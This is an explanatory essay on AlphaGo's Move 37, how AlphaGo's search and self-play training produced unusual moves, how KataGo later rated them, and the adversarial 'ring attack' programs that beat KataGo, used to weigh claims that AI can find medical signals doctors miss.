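# AlphaGo's unconventional moves and the search for signals people have missed, from Go to biomedical data

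## AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and the claim drawn from it

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, though most observers had expected Lee to win. People remember the match mainly for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which expert commentators first took for a mistake. The move has since become a common example in arguments about what machine learning can do for science and medicine. The argument is that if a program could find a good move that masters of a 2,500-year-old game would not have considered, similar programs might find signs of disease that doctors have overlooked in scans, blood tests and genomes. Whether that follows depends partly on what happened in the game and partly on what it means to say that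 nobody could have thought of something.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Black starts. Stones never move, but a player can capture an enemy stone, or a connected chain of them, by filling the last empty point directly next to it. Captured stones come off the board. Capture is more often a threat than a goal. Players aim to wall off empty points, called territory, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives some points for moving second (7.5 in the Seoul match). Another rule stops players from recapturing the same stone back and forth forever. Nearly everything else players know about Go is habit, proverb and pattern, learned from teachers and the records of old games.

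Go has short rules but an enormous number of possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts the number of legal moves at about 250 per turn and the length of a game at about 150 turns. Multiplying the choices at each turn gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, a number of about 360 digits. The figure for chess, with about 35 choices over 80 turns, has about 124 digits. A machine that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. Because no program can play Go by listing every possibility, it has to pick out the few moves worth examining and judge positions without playing them to the end. Human experts do this by intuition, while AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned from human games and from games against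 itself, together with a search through possible continuations.

### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo had already beaten one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. Lee was a much stronger opponent. He held 9 dan, the highest professional rank, and had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, with all five ending in resignation.

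In the second game AlphaGo played black. Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo answered diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Players call this a shoulder hit, and Go Magic's *Katatsuki* explains that it usually serves to reduce the potential of an opponent's stone rather than attack it directly. Shoulder hits are common, but this one looked wrong because it was so high. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) repeats a saying that the third line is for territory and the fourth is for influence, which is the effect that stones have on the area around them. In the familiar shoulder hit, a player on the fourth line presses down on a stone on the third. The opponent gets a thin strip along the edge, and the player who pressed gets influence towards the centre. One line higher, the strip is four lines deep, which players traditionally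 considered too much to give away.

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, was explaining the game on the English-language broadcast. A viewer in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that Redmond put AlphaGo's stone on his demonstration board, then moved it elsewhere, assuming the move had been relayed incorrectly. *The story of AlphaGo*, a Google Arts & Culture page from a 2019 exhibition, also describes a commentator checking his screens for an error. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Another professional, An Younggil, called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and thought Lee's answer was exquisite.

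Lee resigned after 211 moves. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that he told the press afterwards he was "quite speechless" and had never felt he was leading. It describes Move 37 as the apparent turning point, though stronger programs have since cast doubt on that. Lee says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page that he thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move, which convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative".

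The best-known fact about Move 37 is Google's report, after the match, that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. The estimate came from a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, here the probability that a strong human would choose it. With 36 stones on the board, 325 points were free, so the network gave Move 37 about one thirtieth of the probability it would have had if the player were choosing a free point at random. The estimate measures only how surprising the move was, and plenty of terrible moves would have earned a similar rating. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, acknowledges on the exhibition page that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, and that a move counts as creative only if it also works.

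Lee also played a move to which Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 rating. In the fourth game, playing White and apparently losing, he wedged a stone between two black ones near the middle of the board at move 78. The Chinese professional Gu Li, who had not seen it coming, called it a divine move. Hassabis (2016) reported that day, in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, that AlphaGo erred immediately afterwards. It resigned after move 180. The next day Redmond went back over the position and became convinced that the move "didn't actually work", according to Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, because a correct answer would have refuted it. But Lee still thought of it during the game, so a rating of 1 in 10,000 cannot by itself mean that a move lies outside what people can conceive.

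### What proponents conclude from it

Before the Seoul match, Hassabis said he hoped that the same methods would one day extend to "complex disease analysis", according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, a report on the games against Fan Hui. After the match, Google wrote in a post that AlphaGo had found solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider", and that similar technology might find solutions that people do not see in other areas.

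Ten years after the match, Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that Move 37 "proved to be decisive" because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. He says the move also demonstrated that a program could go beyond imitating experts and find new strategies, and he presents DeepMind's later scientific work, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as a continuation of that success. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), who runs DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, that AlphaGo "proved that AI could transcend human intuition". He calls a learned strategy that handles more complexity than people can "machine intuition", and he thinks biology is the natural place to try it because living things are full of hidden structure that people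 struggle to perceive.

Both men work for the company that built the programs. Neither sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to need three. The first is that a learning system found something good in Go that experts had missed. The second is that it could do so because it looked at more possibilities than people can and did not share their habits. The third is that biomedical data also hold more possibilities than people can look through, and doctors have habits, so a learning system should find things there that doctors have missed. The third step is the doubtful one, because it assumes that whatever let AlphaGo check its unusual ideas is also available in medicine.

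One of the examples Hassabis offers is the AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents. It arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. Its speed is impressive, but because the researchers already had the idea, the example doesn't show that AI can find what people could not.

Hassabis writes that Move 37 was a glimpse of thinking outside the box, but that "true original invention will require something more." A system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy within an existing game. This limit matters less for medical scans than it might seem, because a model that looks for signs of a known disease in a known kind of scan is also working on a problem that people have defined, and it only needs to find a new strategy.

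### Three meanings of "beyond human conception"

People who cite Move 37 tend to slide between three claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that a finding was *unexpected to experts*, meaning they would hardly ever have chosen or noticed it. Moves 37 and 78 both qualify. Halicin, which Kohli describes, may be a medical example. In 2019 Regina Barzilay and her team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a neural network to search a large digital library of molecules for antibiotics. It picked out a compound that others had studied as a diabetes treatment and dropped, and the compound killed drug-resistant bacteria. Chemists already had it in their catalogues and could have understood the idea of using it as an antibiotic, but they had not thought of it.

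A finding is *new but learnable* if experts lacked the idea but can learn it once shown. The early 3-3 invasion in Go is a clear example. A player takes a corner by placing a stone on the point three lines in from each edge. Textbooks advised against this in the opening because the usual continuation gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it kept the corner and gave away less. Baker and Fan report that at least one professional had tried it in an official game by April 2017. In medicine, suppose a model uses a microscope slide to predict how a cancer will progress, and its developers discover that it relies on the texture of the healthy tissue around the tumour. If pathologists can learn to grade that texture by eye, and their own predictions improve, they have gained medical knowledge and could in principle do without the model.

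The strongest claim is that a finding is *beyond learning*, meaning that experts cannot learn it even when taught. Move 37 is a possible candidate. The main developer of KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo was, argues in *what was so great about move 37* that it is "not the kind of move that can be verbally explained", because it rests on a feeling for which shapes will be useful fifty or a hundred moves later. But people learn many things that nobody can put into words, and the developer thinks professionals who practise with modern programs could come to share some of that feeling. A better candidate is the whole-board judgement behind such moves. Professionals have practised against strong programs for years and still sometimes out-calculate them in sharp fights, but the developer has never heard of one beating them at the slow accumulation of small advantages. A medical example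 would be a model that detects a weak heart from an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, when cardiologists still did no better than chance after studying thousands of traces labelled with the answers. Kohli expects findings of this kind when he asks what happens once our tools "uncover truths we struggle to grasp".

Records of what experts normally do can show that a finding was unexpected, but only a teaching experiment can show that people can learn it. It is hard to show that people cannot learn it, since a failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was poor. The difference also matters to patients, because a doctor who cannot learn a sign has to rely on the model instead of checking the sign directly.

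### How to tell whether a model has found anything

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A toy network with a single weight might predict blood pressure by multiplying a person's age by 2. For a 50-year-old, it predicts 100. If the measured value is 120, training raises the weight a little, say to 2.1, which brings the prediction to 105, and then moves on to the next person. Real networks are trained on the same principle, but with millions of weights and millions of examples.

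A network with that many weights can also memorise its examples, so researchers hold some back and test on those. DeepMind had this problem with AlphaGo's value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it had not. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network had learned to recognise games rather than judge positions. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself. After training on these, the network's errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Multiple scans of the same patient can mislead a medical model in the same way.

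Medical studies usually report a model's success as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it. Suppose two sick people score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.2. The model ranks three of the four possible sick-healthy pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not reflect how rare the disease is, and when a disease is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 10 people in 1,000 are ill, a test that catches 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people will flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones.

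Testing a model on held-out patients from the same hospital is a weak test, because they share the hospital's machines, staff and record-keeping with the patients it learned from. External validation means testing the model on people from a different place or study. If a model scores 0.90 at the hospital where it was trained and 0.70 at another, some of what it learned was probably specific to the first hospital. A common cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the disease. For example, one clinic might print a stamp on the images of patients it has already referred to a specialist. A model that relies on the stamp fails at a clinic that doesn't use it.

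A confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the outcome, can be harder to catch. It can make a prediction succeed for the wrong reason. A model trained on photographs of hands could predict lung cancer from yellow stains on the fingers, because smoking causes both. It might well pass external validation, since smoking stains fingers in every country. The statistical signal would be real, even if no doctor had ever used it, but the model would only have detected that the patient smokes, which the doctor could have learned by asking.

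## How AlphaGo chose moves that people would not

AlphaGo first learned moves from people, and during a game it used a model of human play to decide which moves to examine first. It could still choose Move 37, which the model gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a person, because its final choice depended on how moves turned out when it played ahead. In January 2016, two months before the Seoul match, Silver and colleagues published the design of the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015.

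### Learning from human games and from self-play

The team first trained a policy network to imitate strong players. It learned from about 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between highly ranked players on KGS, a website for playing Go. For each position, training raised the probability that the network gave to the human's move. The most accurate version's top choice matched the human's move in 57% of positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

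Such a network learns what people tend to do, including their mistakes. The team therefore improved a copy through self-play, with more than a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely in similar positions and the loser's moves less likely. Because training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by 50 points, people who judge a position by counting territory can find the resulting moves slack.

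The team tested the improved network against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ran 100,000 simulated games before each move, while the network chose its moves without looking ahead and won 85% of the games. The best earlier network of this kind, which had learned only by imitation, had won 11%. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a post about a lecture at Cornell University, attributes the 11% to AlphaGo's own imitation network, but in the paper it is the older network's result. AlphaGo's imitation network was probably much better than that. In the paper's tournament ratings, it scored 1,517 without search and Pachi scored 1,298, a gap that normally corresponds to winning about 78% of games. The direct match between AlphaGo's two networks, in which the self-play network won more than 80% of games, is therefore a fairer measure of what self-play added.

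A policy network suggests moves but does not estimate who is winning. AlphaGo used a value network to judge positions. Its output ranged from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, with 0 meaning an even chance. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that programs had to learn from data because nobody had found good hand-written rules for playing Go.

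To produce the 30 million self-play positions for training the value network, the team had the imitation network choose the moves for both sides up to a random point in each game. The program then played one legal move at random, and the self-play network played out the rest. The team trained the value network on the position just after the random move, with the final result as its label. The random move was meant to make the positions more varied, but it also exposed the value network to moves that no sensible player would choose. Most of these moves were presumably bad, but the results would have reflected whether a move hurt, did no harm or helped. Records of human games contain few positions that follow such moves.

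### How the search picks a move

During a game, AlphaGo used these networks in a tree search, which looks ahead by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves to the edge of what the program has explored so far. The program evaluates the position it finds there and passes the result back to every move along the line. For each move it keeps the average of these results, Q, and the number of visits, N. At every step of a simulation it takes the move with the highest total of

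Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gave it before any search. "Total visits" counts the visits to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores, which was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The second part of the formula is a bonus that favors moves with a high prior or few visits. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move and slowly grows as it visits others.

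AlphaGo evaluated each position at the edge of its search by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, in which a simpler policy played the game to the end. That policy matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 millionths of a second per move, compared with 3 thousandths for the full policy network. AlphaGo averaged the two results, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a position with an estimate of 0.3 scored 0.65 if the playout was a win and −0.35 if it was a loss. A single playout is unreliable, but much of the error averages out over thousands of them. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most often, because a few unusual results can distort an average more easily than a count.

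The priors came from the imitation network, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the whole program played better this way. They suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo's search therefore favored, at first, moves that people would consider.

Suppose the search has made 10,000 visits from the current position. The square root is 100, and multiplying by c gives 500. A familiar move has a prior of 0.3 and has had 3,000 visits, so its bonus is 500 × 0.3 / 3,001, or just under 0.05. A strange move has a prior of 0.0001 and has had no visits, so its bonus is 500 × 0.0001 / 1, or 0.05. The strange move's bonus is slightly larger, even though the model of human play rated the familiar move 3,000 times as likely. If both moves have a Q of 0, the search tries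 the strange one before returning to the familiar one.

One visit halves the strange move's bonus to 0.025. Suppose the move's evaluation is −0.3, which means roughly a 35% chance of winning. Its total falls to −0.275, and the search goes back to the familiar moves. If those stay at 0, the search will not try the strange move again until it has run about 1.5 million simulations.

Now suppose the evaluation is 0.2 instead, a 60% chance of winning. The strange move's total is then 0.225 and the familiar move's is 0.05, so the next simulation tries the strange move again. With more visits, the search examines the opponent's best replies, and many clever-looking moves fail at this stage. If the strange move's average stays near 0.2, it gets almost every visit from then on. After about 3,000 of those visits, it has more visits than the familiar move, and AlphaGo plays it if the search ends then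 or later.

The wait is longer when the familiar moves are already working well. If they had a Q of 0.1, an untried move starting at 0 would get its first visit only after about 58,000 visits in total. The formula does not exclude any legal move, although Hassabis writes that AlphaGo considered only the most promising paths. A low prior delays a move, which matters only if time runs out before the search tries it. The program uses the same rule to examine its opponent's replies, so a strong reply with a tiny prior, such as Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, can go almost unexamined until the opponent plays it.

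These numbers are illustrative and do not reconstruct Move 37. The real program ran many simulations at once and rescaled the imitation network's probabilities before using them as priors. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the later version that played in Seoul as similar in most regards to the one in the 2016 paper, with larger networks and more training. The main difference was that its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search. The team repeated this process several times, so when the search found a good but unusual move in one round, the next value network could learn from games that contained it.

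Both the search and the learned judgement contributed to AlphaGo's strength. In the 2016 tournament, the imitation network had a rating of 1,517 without search. Adding search raised its rating to 2,416 with fast playouts alone and to 2,177 with the value network alone. The full program on a single machine reached 2,890. A gap of 230 points meant winning 79% of games.

Move 37 in particular may have depended more on AlphaGo's learned judgement than on its search. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed by Coconote, a member of the DeepMind team says during the first game that the search looks at most 50 or 60 moves ahead. Hassabis says the stone played at Move 37 became useful about a hundred moves later. If both are right, the search tree cannot have reached that point. Fast playouts did run to the end of the game, but with poor moves. Much of the support for Move 37 must then have come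 from the value network, which had learned from the results of self-play how often similar positions led to a win.

### What the 1 in 10,000 figure measures

The 1-in-10,000 figure came from the policy network that imitated human players, as Dean also notes. In the film, a DeepMind team member describes looking it up after the commentators had said that no human would play the move. Google DeepMind writes more loosely on its website that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which could be misread as the chance that AlphaGo itself would play it. AlphaGo played whichever move had the most visits at the end of the search, rather than drawing moves at random from the policy network's probabilities.

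Even as an estimate of what people would play, the 1 in 10,000 figure is rough. The network's top choice matched the human's 57% of the time, but this does not show that people play moves rated at 1 in 10,000 that rarely. Checking that would require collecting a very large number of moves with such ratings and counting how many of them people played. The 2016 network had also learned from games on a public server, and top professionals may choose differently.

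AlphaGo had a separate measure of quality, its estimate of the chance of winning. The film shows the team watching this estimate during the fourth game, when it fell sharply after Lee's move 78. For Move 37, the film gives only the chance that a human would play it, and neither DeepMind's website nor Hassabis's anniversary essay gives a winning chance. These accounts establish that the search ended up favouring Move 37, but not by how much. The available ratings of the move's quality come from later programs such as KataGo.

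### Programs that never saw a human game

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its designers gave it the rules, and it began by playing at random. One network supplied both the move probabilities and the estimate of who was winning, and the search no longer used fast playouts.

The main change was that the results of the search became the targets for training. Before each move in a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded what share of the visits each move received. These shares are written π. When the game ended, it recorded the winner as z, either +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities, p, and its estimate of the result, v, to make this quantity as small as possible:

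(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term shrinks as the estimate gets closer to the real result. The second, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.)

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.01, but the search finds that the move works and spends 40% of its visits there. Training then raises the probability towards 0.4. In later games, the search starts with that move near the top of its list and can spend its time on what comes afterwards. In the original AlphaGo, the priors came from a fixed model of human play, so a move that people avoided kept its low prior however often the search found it to be good.

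This method could have kept the program from revising its early estimates, since a move with a tiny probability gets few visits and so its probability stays tiny. To prevent this, the designers mixed random noise into the priors during self-play. The noise made up a quarter of each prior in the current position, so the search sometimes explored moves thoroughly even though the network had rated them very unlikely. The search could still reject such a move if it was bad.

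After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It had learned without human games, but it also had a better network design, which Silver and colleagues measured separately and found to be worth about 1,200 rating points. To isolate the effect of the training method, they trained a network of the same design to imitate human games and gave it a similar search. This program was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

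The team also tracked which corner sequences the program played as it trained. Go players use the term joseki for standard corner sequences that generations of players have worked out as fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero found common human joseki without having seen any, but it later dropped some of them. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a 3-3 invasion that professionals also play, but it later switched to a variation that the paper describes as previously unknown. The program also learned in a different order from people, mastering ladders only late in training. Ladders are chases in which one player threatens capture move after move across the board, and beginners learn about them early.

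Google DeepMind (2017) said in its announcement that AlphaGo Zero had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Comparing its moves with those in professional games gives a better idea of how closely its play resembled that of people. After three days of self-play, the network's top choice matched the professional's move 49% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a network trained on human games. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was much stronger and matched professionals slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. Self-play thus led the program to the professional's move about half the time, which is independent evidence that human players had understood a good deal about the game.

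DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it did not use the fact that rotating a Go board leaves the game unchanged. In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, then the top conventional engine, which combined a fast search with human-written rules for judging positions. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, described one of their games in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row, and Stockfish's evaluation put Stockfish comfortably ahead, while AlphaZero's evaluation favoured its position over the pawns. Silver explained that Stockfish judged positions by human standards and could not easily recognise one that broke them.

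### Where the unusual moves came from

The number of positions AlphaGo examined doesn't explain its originality, though proponents of the Move 37 argument often stress how many possibilities a machine can examine. AlphaGo did examine far more than a person can, but Silver and colleagues report that against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had in its match with Garry Kasparov. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives AlphaZero's speed in chess as 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish should therefore have played more original moves than AlphaZero if originality came from quantity alone.

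Freedom from human habits is a better but incomplete explanation. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can find strong, unfamiliar moves without human examples, but not that human examples prevent a program from finding them. The Seoul version had learned from people and still played Move 37. AlphaGo Master, a version from January 2017 that used the newer training method but started from human games, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-made inputs and fast playouts, so the result cannot show how much the human games held Master back.

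All these programs had a way to find out whether an unfamiliar move worked. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out the exact position after any sequence of moves, including sequences nobody had ever played, and score any finished game without error. Trying a bad move took a fraction of a second of computing time. Silver told MIT Technology Review that the process is "like a million mini-discoveries, one after another". Each discovery began as a move the program could try, and the result of the game showed whether to keep it.

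## What stronger programs and hostile opponents revealed about the moves

AlphaGo's search selected Move 37, but AlphaGo could have been wrong. One way to check is to give the same position to a stronger program. Most people who do this use KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019 and still leads. KataGo learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

### How KataGo rates Move 37

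In December 2019 the Go analysis site AI Sensei ran KataGo on the second game. The site's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. In the online discussion of the move, Wu reports that a later KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, so the move is one of the first KataGo examines.

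The 1 in 10,000 figure was a forecast of human play. KataGo's network learned from the results of its own searches, so its 25% is closer to a forecast of what the search will choose. The gap between the two numbers reflects how far a self-taught program is from a model of human play in 2016, and isn't evidence that people now find the move less surprising.

Wu also says that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over Move 37 and the moves around it, that both players had other options of about equal value, and that Lee's reply was fine. But Hassabis calls the move decisive.

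The steady evaluation is weaker evidence against Hassabis than it looks. A program's estimate for a position is already based on the player to move finding a good move, so playing one barely changes the estimate, and usually only a mistake shifts it much. If a program gives Black a 60% chance both before and after a move, the move could still have been essential, because the best alternative might have left Black with 45%. Black could have done without the move only if an alternative would also have left Black with 60%. Wu's remark that other moves were about equally good is therefore what counts against "decisive".

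KataGo's evidence is a better guide to the move's value on the board than how useful the stone later became, which is what Hassabis points to. Both players chose their later moves with the stone already in place, and AlphaGo would naturally have steered towards positions where it helped. KataGo can estimate how the game would have gone if AlphaGo had moved elsewhere.

KataGo's estimate assumes strong play by both sides, so it leaves out any effect on Lee's state of mind. A move can be one of several equally good choices against another program and still make a human opponent use more time and lose confidence. Neither Wu nor Hassabis has measured this effect. Wu also doesn't give margins in points or search settings, although anyone can download KataGo and repeat the analysis. On present evidence, Move 37 was a good move that surprised people, but something else probably decided the game.

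### Judgement and calculation

Wu explains the surprise by distinguishing skill in sharp positions from skill in smooth ones. In a sharp position, the result depends on calculating the right sequence exactly. For example, when two surrounded chains are racing to capture each other, a player who miscounts by one move can lose thirty points. A smooth position offers many reasonable moves, each with advantages and drawbacks, and no sequence proves that one is best.

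Move 37 came in a smooth position. According to Wu, a good player can easily see the plausible continuations and the shapes they produce. Judging their long-term worth is hard, and he doubts that any person or program could do it by calculation alone.

Wu thinks programs are furthest ahead of people in smooth positions and weakest at sharp calculation, though still better than people on average. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that a KataGo network choosing moves without any search was comparable to a top-100 European player. This supports Wu's claim about smooth positions, because a program that doesn't look ahead has to rely on learned judgement.

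A recent match gives some support to the second half. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He had two black stones on the board before White's first move, a head start of about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that Shin was the better calculator in all three games but had difficulty judging the positions he calculated. According to Morse, Shin could read out two quite different continuations, see himself ahead by seven to nine points in both, and not know which was better. Morse says that people usually lose to programs through a long series of errors worth perhaps 0.2 points each, which are too small for a person to identify.

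The conditions of the match favoured Shin's calculation. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, says that he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. It also argues that strong players do best against programs by avoiding fights, because a program that starts one almost certainly has an answer ready. Shin seems to have followed that advice in the last game, which he won by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which relays a Korean news agency, describes that game as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle. Shin's caution doesn't prove that he calculates worse than KataGo, since a player who starts 18 points ahead has good reason to keep the game simple. But avoiding fights would be an odd choice for someone with a clear advantage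 in them.

A larger comparison also suggests that people are weaker than programs in complicated fighting. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared professional games with games between tournament programs. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low throughout. The study evaluated positions with KataGo, which may favour programs built like it. Several fights at once also test judgement, because a player has to decide which one matters most. The result fits Wu's statement that programs are better on average at both skills, and that people win the sharp exchanges only occasionally.

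The novelty of Move 37 was therefore mostly a matter of judgement. Professionals could see where the move led but undervalued it; they had not missed a hidden trick. The 25% that KataGo's network gives the move before searching also suggests this, although that network has learned from a great many earlier searches. A player can check a clever capture by playing it out, but checking a judgement of this kind requires the results of many games, which makes such ideas slower to check and probably slower to teach.

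### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo's ratings are useful only where KataGo is reliable. AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game in Seoul had already shown that a very strong program could go badly wrong in a particular position. Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team find AlphaGo's weaknesses (Fortune, 2016). Wang and colleagues later developed a method to find such weaknesses automatically.

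They trained a second program, an adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When an ordinary self-play program looks ahead, it predicts its opponent's moves as if it were choosing them itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version, and eventually to versions that searched further.

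A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It left a few stones inside areas that KataGo had effectively won. KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer Go those areas did not count for KataGo. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

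The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary won by capturing stones. In a typical game, KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, fills the empty points next to it and takes the whole ring off the board. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, analyzed one such game in *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's estimate passed 90% by move 9, and Pelrine agreed that the adversary's poor opening would have given a strong human a large advantage too, but he thought a person would easily have seen the later trap.

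The adversary won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any professional in normal play. These are Wang and colleagues' results against KataGo without the change to its passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

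The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so searching more is not a practical defence. The search probably helps so little because the network guiding it rates the ring as safe.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and did not produce a good Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records two games in which Tony Wang, an amateur and one of the researchers, beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all three results.

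Pelrine then learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a program, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each program using 100,000 visits per move. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. Others have since used the method against several more programs. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* credits Shin with being the first person to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it years earlier and without a handicap.

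The ring attack is a clearer example than Move 37 of something new that people can learn. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A program found the attack, and a person learned it from examples. His win rate shows that the attack works and that he understood it. However, it exploits a weakness in certain programs and would be of little use against a human opponent, who would save the ring.

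### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that searched only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the newer networks. It began winning again, taking 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

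In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training of this kind would solve the problem. A new adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, playing at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from that attack to the training. Another adversary, which aimed for larger, oblong rings, still won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, playing at 65,536 visits.

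They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary led KataGo into positions where it gave away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture a stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it. The adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did less well when KataGo searched more.

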